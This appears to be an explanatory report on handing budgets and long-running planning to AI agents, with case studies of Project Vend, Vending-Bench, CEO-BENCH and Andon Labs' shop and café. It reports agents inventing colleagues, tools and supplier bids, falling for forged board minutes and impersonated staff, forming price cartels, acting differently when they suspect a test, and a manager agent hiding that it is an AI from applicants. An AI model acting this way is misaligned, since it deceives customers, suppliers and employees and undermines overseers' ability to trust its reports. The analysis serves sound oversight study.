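# Delegating long-term planning and resource allocation to autonomous AI agents: oversight, accountability and reversibility

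## What is delegated, and what oversight and reversal mean

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payment accounts or the controls of a building. Most agents do short jobs, like fixing a fault in a program, and a person looks at the result the same day. In delegating long-term planning and resource allocation, the principal, meaning the person or body that gives the agent its goal and authority, hands over a budget, a schedule of weeks or months, and often the direction of staff. The agent decides as it goes what to buy, whom to hire and what to put off. Companies have let agents run small shops and a café, engineers have let software control the cooling of large buildings, and Albania's government has given an AI system the title of minister. Each case raises the same practical questions: what the principal delegated,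 who could stop the system, how errors came to light, and what could be undone afterwards and at what cost.

Suppose that in January the owner of a bicycle-hire business gives an AI agent 100,000 dollars to open a branch in a seaside town by 1 May and then run it.

### How an agent works for months

An agent is built around a model that takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program runs the model in a repeating cycle. The program gives the model the goal, the recent messages and the latest readings, such as the bank balance. The model produces a request to use a tool, for example to send an order to a supplier. The program carries out the request and adds the outcome to the model's input for the next cycle. In the bicycle case, one cycle might consist of reading a landlord's reply, comparing the rent with the budget and sending a counter-offer.

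A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and months of emails and invoices will usually exceed that limit. So the agent keeps notes and starts each new session from them. Anything it didn't write down is lost unless it looks it up again. Mistakes in the notes are worse, because the agent treats them as fact in later sessions. If it wrongly records in February that the landlord will pay for a new floor, it will base the March budget on that. The notes are also poor evidence for an overseer, because the agent wrote them. A proper audit trail (a record of each act, when it happened, under what authority and based on what information) has to draw on sources the agent cannot edit, such as bank statements.

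The agent controls staff, money and time, and decisions about some of these are harder to reverse than others. An owner can cap spending and can sometimes get money back. Staff have rights, and they make plans based on promises. If a mechanic gives up another job for this one, a polite cancellation does not restore what the mechanic lost. Staff also notice things that never appear in an inbox, such as water on the floor. Time is the hardest to recover, because if the branch opens on 1 June, the owner has no way to recover the time lost in May.

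The stage of the work also matters. Opening the branch is a project, with a budget, a deadline and a plain test of whether it is finished. Running the branch has no end point, and its errors tend to be small and repeated rather than few and large, as the project's tend to be. The project also limits later choices, since a shop on the wrong street stays there. The opening is a natural moment for the owner to check everything, but the owner can easily miss it if the same agent carries on.

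### How errors add up

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Small error rates add up over long sequences. If an agent makes n decisions and each is right with probability p, the probability that all are right is pⁿ. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of making 200 decisions without an error. At ten decisions a day, it reaches 200 in less than three weeks. Over six months, or about 1,800 decisions, the chance of making no errors falls to roughly one in 8,000.

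The calculation assumes that every decision is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, none of which is exactly true. Reliability varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' unaided success rate on internal research tasks is 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. Errors are not independent because one false note can spoil twenty later decisions. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes an error-free run more likely but a bad run much worse. Correction changes the result most. If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing 200 decisions with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to about 90%. Without checks, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to achieve the same result.

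METR expresses the length of task that an agent can complete as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's newest measurement, dated 20 November 2026, is in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags. Estimates of horizons this long are unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR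 excludes the runs with cheating, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and only five of the 228 tasks in its suite at that time took people 16 hours or longer. The cautious reading is that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert a day and a half of work. Horizons in hours also cannot simply be multiplied up to months, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon also comes mainly from software tasks that end and that someone can mark, whereas a manager's month consists of many small tasks that affect one another and involve staff and suppliers who may object. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real office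 tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Advice, approval and override

Somebody therefore has to be able to catch the errors, and a principal can arrange this in several ways. The agent may only give advice, in which case a person decides and acts. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent prepares the act but cannot carry it out until a person agrees. Under supervision with override, or "human on the loop", the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. If the person is asleep, a supervised agent still signs the lease, whereas under the other two arrangements it stays unsigned until morning.

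Most principals will want a mixture, such as approval for anything above 5,000 dollars and supervision for the rest. Approving everything would take up the time the owner meant to save by delegating, and people who approve forty requests a day may stop reading them. How often reviewers catch errors is an empirical question, and it matters for laws that require human review.

Santoro (2026) raises a deeper objection to relying on review in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*. He argues that the human in the loop often appears only at the end of a chain of decisions, after others have settled the objectives and trade-offs. He imagines a city that lets a single system coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and then set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols go where recorded crime is high, and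 so record more of it. Officials could review every decision and find no clear error, because the system is doing what its designers specified. Santoro concludes that, before a system acts, governments should build in limits on what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone, and define what triggers a review or a shutdown.

His city is hypothetical, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. The same problem applies to the bicycle shop, where an owner who approves each purchase but never looks at the agent's plan has no say in whether the branch should target day-trippers or residents. Limits set in January cover only what somebody foresaw then, and the agent will still be working in August, so a principal also needs some power to step in.

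### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. The principle was popular but gave designers little guidance. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make it precise, and they intended their account to cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars too. They begin by arguing that control requires more than a person's presence. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may lack the information and options to affect what matters. Even a person with real influence over the outcome may misjudge what the machine can do.

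Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism and arrive at two necessary conditions.

Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that count for people in the situation, and others must be able to verify that it does. Good results so far do not establish this, because the condition also covers what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. They give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Something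 similar could happen in the bicycle shop. The owner tells the agent to keep 10,000 dollars in the bank so that there will be money for wages in October. The agent complies all summer, but in August it signs a contract for winter storage, with the whole fee due in October. This puts the wages at risk even though the balance has not changed. The agent was tracking the balance rather than the owner's reason for it, and the two had coincided until August.

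The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets the condition, even though everyone behaves decently. A software supplier and a trusting shop owner could easily end up in the same position.

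Some writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, say that control requires a human decision close to the act, at least for each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that a person may be in control from a distance and well in advance. But they also deny that following an approved procedure is enough, since the procedure may ask for an assessment of the machine that no commander can make. Requiring a fresh human decision for every act of a long-running agent would leave nothing delegated. Delegation is possible if control can lie in limits set beforehand, provided that someone understands what the limits do and do not cover. Changing the agent's surroundings can also help. Separate lanes can keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it handles badly, and a prepaid card can limit how much an agent that handles money badly can spend.

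The account leaves several questions open, including whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough. It also allows that a system can be fully under control and still serve a bad end. A rougher but more easily applied test is that control is meaningful when the people overseeing the agent have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

Accountability is separate from control. It means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, answer for it and provide a remedy. The owner may be accountable for everything the branch does without knowing what it is doing. A technician who can cut the power has crude control but owes the customers no explanation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a strict legal duty does not give commanders control if they lack the training to exercise it, and that blaming people who lacked control is unfair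 and may be hard to sustain in court. Larger organisations can try to combine accountability and control through an oversight board, separate from day-to-day management, that sets the limits of delegation, receives reports and can suspend the delegation. If the board meets quarterly and reads only the agent's own summaries, it will be accountable but have little control.

### What anyone can undo

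Stopping an agent leaves its past acts in place. Some are reversible: the owner can restore last week's price list from a saved copy, which engineers call a rollback. Others are compensable. Nobody can erase a double charge on a customer's card, but a refund offsets it, and such a new act is a compensating action. An act is irreversible if its effects allow neither restoration nor adequate offset, as with an injury caused by a neglected brake. (Developers of software for undoing agents' actions use finer classes.)

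The same act can move from one class to another as time passes, so the cost of undoing an error depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose the agent orders forty bicycles for 24,000 dollars, twice as many as the branch needs. The supplier allows free cancellation for two days, and after that it keeps 20%, or 4,800 dollars. After delivery, the owner can only resell the surplus at second-hand prices.

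A commitment is an act that binds future resources, such as a lease, an order or a hire, whether or not any money has moved. Owners can easily notice one late, because the bank balance is a poor guide to what an agent has done. If the agent signs a five-year lease at 3,000 dollars a month and pays one month on signing, the accounts show 3,000 dollars spent, but the business has committed to 180,000. A clause that lets the tenant leave after a year would cut that commitment to 36,000, but an owner who watches only the payments would see no difference between the two contracts.

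The owner also needs a fallback, a simpler, known way of running the business that takes over when the automated system fails or someone switches it off. For a bicycle shop, this might be a paper booking sheet and a person with the keys. Without a fallback, switching off the agent means closing the branch, so the owner will hesitate to use the override even though it is formally available.

A second rough formula brings these points together:

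irrecoverable loss ≈ commitment rate × time to detect and stop × share that cannot be recovered

The first two factors give the exposure, which is the value an agent can wrongly commit before someone notices and stops it. For example, suppose an agent commits 1,500 dollars a day, its owner reads the accounts every Monday, and stopping the orders takes another day. An error that begins just after the Monday check can run for eight days, an exposure of 12,000 dollars. If the owner can recover only three quarters of that, the loss is 3,000 dollars. Reading the accounts daily would cut the eight days to two and the loss to 750 dollars. A spending cap would instead limit the daily rate, and generous cancellation terms would reduce the share that cannot be recovered.

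The formula assumes that the agent makes commitments at a steady rate and that all of them are wrong during the interval; if only some are, the rate should count only those. It treats the unrecoverable share as fixed, although the bicycle order suggests that the share grows with delay, so that doubling the delay more than doubles the loss. It also leaves out harm to other people and the income lost while someone sorts out the problem. The steady rate is the weakest assumption for an agent that can sign contracts. Such an agent could average 1,500 dollars a day and still take on a 180,000-dollar lease in one afternoon, and checking the accounts more often will not help much if the landlord has countersigned by evening. The owner needs a ceiling on any single commitment, or a rule that a person signs, to guard against that sort of error.

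## Project Vend: an AI manager supervised by an AI chief executive

For about a month in the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its written instructions, it owned a vending machine, had to generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

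Claudius had a starting balance, a web search tool and a place to keep notes. It chose what to stock and when to reorder, and it set the checkout prices. Its customers were Anthropic's employees, who wrote to it on Slack. It had to hire people from Andon Labs by the hour for physical work such as restocking, though it could ask them questions for free. Claudius had less authority to spend than its instructions implied. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it, so every order went to people who could refuse to fill it. But Claudius could still discount away the shop's profit, and give away the stock already in the fridge, without anyone's consent.

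### The first phase

Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful substances, but it lost money. When a customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large number of cubes, which it later sold at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to send money to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo.

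Staff persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes and then to apply them to prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Customers had spotted the error early, but nobody with authority over the agent ensured that the correction lasted, so the losses continued.

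Claudius's own notes were no more reliable as a check. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, although no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not establish what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

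### Better records, set procedures and a new boss

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it blamed many of the failures on missing tools and on the model's training to be helpful. For the second phase, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), it changed several things at once. Claudius moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It received a customer database and stock records that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could browse suppliers' websites and send payment links, which let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no means of paying for purchases, so that a person had to approve each one. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation.

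The company also made Claudius follow procedures. In the first phase, the agent had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that helped most. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise. Based on Anthropic's charts, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports margins above 40% for branded stress balls and a loss of about 50% on each branded hat.

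Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a private Slack channel. In one message, Seymour Cash required chief executive approval for all financial decisions and ruled out margins below 50%.

After Seymour Cash was appointed chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, so the ratio alone does not prove that the supervision failed. But leniency had partly moved from discounts and free items to refunds, which tripled over the same period, and store credits, which doubled. Anthropic notes that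 refunds and store credits gave up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

The business did become profitable. According to The Decoder's reading of the weekly figures, heavy losses in April and May gave way to steady profit from October 2025 onwards. Anthropic suggests that this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. The figures are not enough to tell whether this is right, because the models, tools, prompts and locations all changed along the way, and the customers, Anthropic's own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The agents also still needed a great deal of human help to stack shelves and get them out of trouble with customers, and any firm copying the arrangement would have to pay for that help.

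### Why the second agent added so little

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one misses. Suppose a manager wrongly agrees to 20 requests in every 100, and a supervisor overlooks one bad request in five. Four bad requests get through if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 do if both make the same mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks that is why they shared so many blind spots. The model's developers had trained it to be helpful to whoever was writing to it, and in a shop those are mostly customers who want something. Anthropic reports no comparison with a chief executive built on a different model, so the explanation is plausible but untested here.

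The chief executive also had poor information about the business, because it relied on Claudius to report what customers had said, much as the owner of the bicycle business relies on summaries written by the agent. Since the two agents could talk without limit, their conversations drifted off topic, and Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that they had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

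Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, describes a chief executive agent that was waiting for Andon Labs' staff to process refunds by hand. After about half an hour without a reply, it was describing a "nuclear" payment crisis and filling its records with practically meaningless tasks. The supervisor was meant to reduce the amount of material people had to read, but it was adding to it. More aggressive prompting later curbed some of this behaviour in Project Vend.

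Andon Labs also uses separate oversight agents that read the shop agents' messages and report clear misbehaviour to people in real time. They do not manage anyone or take part in the conversation, which removes one way a supervisor can be drawn in. To save money, each sees only a short, overlapping stretch of messages, so it often cannot tell whether a statement is true. Andon Labs therefore has another model review longer stretches of the history from time to time to look for misconduct that develops slowly, although this review happens only after the event.

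Asking the agent itself is a weak substitute for either. A co-founder of Andon Labs asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a nonexistent tool for filling a shopping cart, including its name and settings, and did not admit to inventing it even when threatened with shutdown. An agent running on another model named four members of a pricing team, all fictional. A proper audit trail would have immediately shown that both answers were false.

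The price-checking procedure succeeded because it brought in the supplier's price, a fact from outside the conversation. A customer could flatter an agent into believing that a cube should cost 10 dollars, but that wouldn't change what the supplier charged. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, failed because it was giving a second opinion on the same persuasive request. But procedures cover only what somebody thought to include. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, Seymour Cash looked up wholesale prices and settled on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or 260 dollars, with the two sides to pay each other any difference. No procedure required either agent to check the law, and the deal would have broken the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts in the United States. Another employee who knew of the law pointed this out, and Seymour Cash cancelled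 the plan before anyone was bound.

### Taking stock and authority by argument

People caught the other errors in the same informal way. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Project Vend's overseers had to step in to restore Seymour Cash.

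In November 2025 Anthropic gave reporters at the Wall Street Journal a machine for three weeks. One of them, Joanna Stern, ran it and wrote an account that To Vima republished. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius had 1,000 dollars and could make single purchases of up to 80 dollars on its own. The machine had no sensors or locks, so Stern loaded the stock and logged it by hand.

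The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then the paper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. After more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another cited a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius set every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the 80-dollar limit, so either a person let the order through or the limit failed. By then the business was more than 1,000 dollars in the red.

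After a week the Journal received the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It turned down price cuts and special requests for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet past produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and minutes of an invented board meeting, which said the board had suspended the chief executive's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour Cash, who accepted them after discussing them with Claudius, and everything was free again.

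Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because so much text had built up. Andon Labs' founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), had earlier found some evidence against this as a general explanation. In *Vending-Bench*, their simulation of a vending business, they saw no clear link between agents' breakdowns and when the agents' memory filled up. That evidence isn't decisive, because those were older models failing in other ways. But forged minutes could mislead even an agent with plenty of spare memory if it cannot check who sits on the board.

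Everyone in the newsroom could see that the prices were zero, but a shop cannot count on customers to report errors in their favour. How much could be put right depended on what had already left the machine. The newsroom returned the PlayStation and kept the fish as a pet, but the snacks and wine were gone. Andon Labs eventually switched Claudius off.

The agent running another of Andon Labs' machines had a similar weakness. It could see only the display names of Slack users, so people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced it to resell Apple laptops for 5 dollars each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. This requirement also limited the damage when an agent declared a "Happy Hour" and offered everything for a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It took on orders worth about 493,345 dollars for 40 dollars of revenue. After someone questioned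 the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders, before anyone had bought the goods to fill them.

Requiring approval for an agent's purchases does not stop it from committing the shop in other ways. During the Happy Hour, a customer bought 50,000 dollars of store credit for 1,000 dollars, and the agent then let him pay the 1,000 dollars out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of 49,000 dollars, though the real loss would depend on how much credit the shop honoured. The agent had made no purchase, so there was nothing for anyone to approve. An owner would need to cap credits and discounts as well as spending. Changes to these caps should come through a channel that customers cannot write to, since forged minutes and a copied profile both worked by imitating the people in charge.

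### A simulated year of vending

Simulations can be rerun, and mistakes in them don't lose real money as they do in an office trial. In the original Vending-Bench, the agent starts with 500 dollars and pays 2 dollars a day for its machine. It emails suppliers, with a language model writing their replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. Backlund and Petersson scored each run by adding the agent's cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale cost of unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2,218 dollars over five runs, compared with 844 for a person who tried the task once for five hours, but its worst run ended at 476. In its shortest run, the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

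Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has AI agents run a simulated business for a year and scores them only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of 15,515 dollars. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged 14,428 dollars, xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged 10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 9,235. These agents keep a business going for a year far more reliably than the models of early 2025. However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars, though nobody has reported a person achieving this.

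The newer models also treat the other side of a bargain very differently than Claudius did. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in a version with several competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 11,182 dollars while fabricating rival suppliers' bids. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that suppliers had agreed to, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

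Misconduct does not guarantee a high score, since Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5, but the scoring can reward it. A supplier cheated near the end of the year has no next year in which to refuse business, and a refund the agent avoids paying adds to the balance. The final balance does not distinguish gains from good buying from gains from theft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies to both generations of agent. An honest owner wants profit within limits. Claudius neglected profit by responding to whatever pleased the customer in front of it, while the later agents neglected the limits by responding to the balance.

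Some models also take into account that they may be in a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 declining to fix prices because it was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well because it expects the simulation to punish bad conduct might behave differently where it expects no punishment.

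The effect can also lower a score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article on a result Andon Labs posted, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. Its ranking may understate how well it would run a business it believed to be real.

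### A simulated software firm

Running a vending machine involves few decisions. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-BENCH* (2026) is a harder test in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, support requests and social media. Competitors improve their products and the economy changes. The simulation ends early if cash falls below zero. Fixed rules determine almost all outcomes because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they see in Vending-Bench. There, a language model plays the supplier and can reward promises that no real supplier would accept.

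Each of the 16 models was run three times. The table shows the four models whose best runs had the most cash, along with a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model.

| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
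| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | not reported |

Even in their best runs, only the first three models finished above the starting million. An owner gets only one run, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose best run came close to the top, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its others. A modest set of rules beat every agent, although the rule-based program had an advantage because Chen and colleagues searched through versions of its rules and kept the best. *AutoVend* (2026) reports a similar result for a network of vending machines where each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based method of stock control. For routine decisions of this kind, a principal might do better to give the agent a good rule than to rely on its judgement.

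The cash figures also don't reflect whether each company still had customers. GPT-5.6 Sol ran its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run. Both still scored well because the test counts cash on hand, but a real owner would have been left with money and no business to run. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week.

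None of these simulations has staff who can lose a job, a supplier who can sue, or anyone like the engineer with the illegal onion contract. A formula or another model determines how the simulated people behave, and no harm lasts beyond the final day. The simulations can measure whether an agent stays organised and how it treats others when only money counts. There is much less evidence from real trading. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up and run actual businesses. Those listed include a Santa-themed site with four sales and a loss of 177 dollars, and a printer of funeral programmes with two sales and a loss of 503 dollars. The office fridge led to larger ventures. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI agents were running shops and cafés within a year.

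## Andon Market and Andon Café: staff, contracts and premises under an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, opened two businesses under AI managers: Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm. Both have a landlord, employees and outside suppliers, which Project Vend's office fridge did not need. In each case one agent set up the business in an empty room and then stayed on to run it.

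The San Francisco agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month. The lab gave Luna a budget of 100,000 dollars, a company credit card and web access to set up a shop there and run it profitably. The rent comes to 270,000 dollars over three years and would use up Luna's budget in a little over 13 months. People therefore made the largest commitment, and Andon Labs will have to pay any rent that Luna's budget and the shop's earnings don't cover.

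Luna could decide most of what happened inside the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, describes it placing orders and setting staff rotas without approval, and taking some matters to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs. According to Moneywise, the lab's staff still approved significant purchases. The lab therefore combined prior approval for large spending with supervision and the power to override for everything else. As part of that supervision, a separate automated system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its written instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in over Slack.

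### Fitting out and staffing the shop

Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It also registered the business for rubbish and recycling collection and arranged for ADT to install a security system. Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, was its main human contact.

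Luna made some mistakes during the fit-out that a manager in the shop would have avoided. It tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan for the storefront. The Next Web suspects that Luna got stuck near the top of an alphabetical list of countries on the business directory Yelp. This sort of error does little harm, because somebody soon notices that the painter cannot come. Luna also could not reproduce its own logo, a moon with a face, so every version on the merchandise and the mural came out slightly different. Anyone comparing two versions would have noticed, but only after the mural had been painted.

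Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. Andon Labs disclosed the behaviour in its own launch post, which daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises. Applicants were unlikely to discover it themselves, since a person who assumes the caller is human has no reason to ask. The lab had given Luna the goal of a well-staffed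 shop, and Luna treated honesty towards applicants as something it could trade against that goal. A rule requiring disclosure in every advertisement would have removed Luna's choice over whether to tell them.

Success reports that Luna set the pay of the women it hired 2 dollars an hour below that of the man. Luna hired far too few people for this to show bias, and the man may have had more experience. But an employer must be able to explain such a gap, and Luna's account of its reasons, months later, would be weak evidence, because the agents in Andon Labs' vending machines had already made up tools and colleagues when staff questioned them.

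### Running the shop

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on the shop floor. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds that Luna often reordered products that did not sell. Poor reorders are harder for employees to notice than a pile of seat covers, because they look like any other delivery unless someone checks them against the sales figures.

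Luna caught at least one of its own errors without help. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea. Within minutes of the call, it sent an email admitting the mistake and saying it did not know why it had made it.

Luna was generous with employees. It granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, and it offered to lend an employee money. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna and the Stockholm agent together approved all 26 leave requests they received. Luna also approved a seven-day working week, which may have broken California's labour law, since employers there can owe extra pay for work on seven days in a row. The Hustle writes that Luna "nearly" broke labour laws, which suggests somebody corrected the schedule in time. Otherwise, any claim would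 have gone to Andon Labs, the legal employer.

Luna monitors the shop through security cameras. After seeing an employee use a smartphone during a quiet hour, it changed the employee handbook.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorized staff to do so. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and sometimes did not reply. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

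The shop had a competent person at the counter and goods on the shelf but could not make a sale, because it had no fallback for a simple failure that any business relying on one agent should expect. A card reader, a price list and permission to use them would have been enough. The lack of a fallback also gave the people at Andon Labs a reason to hesitate before switching Luna off.

### The café in Stockholm

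The agent Mona started work at Andon Café on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Mona reportedly ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs had again secured the premises and provided the starting capital. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the company gave Mona short instructions: run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details alone, and ask for new tools if necessary.

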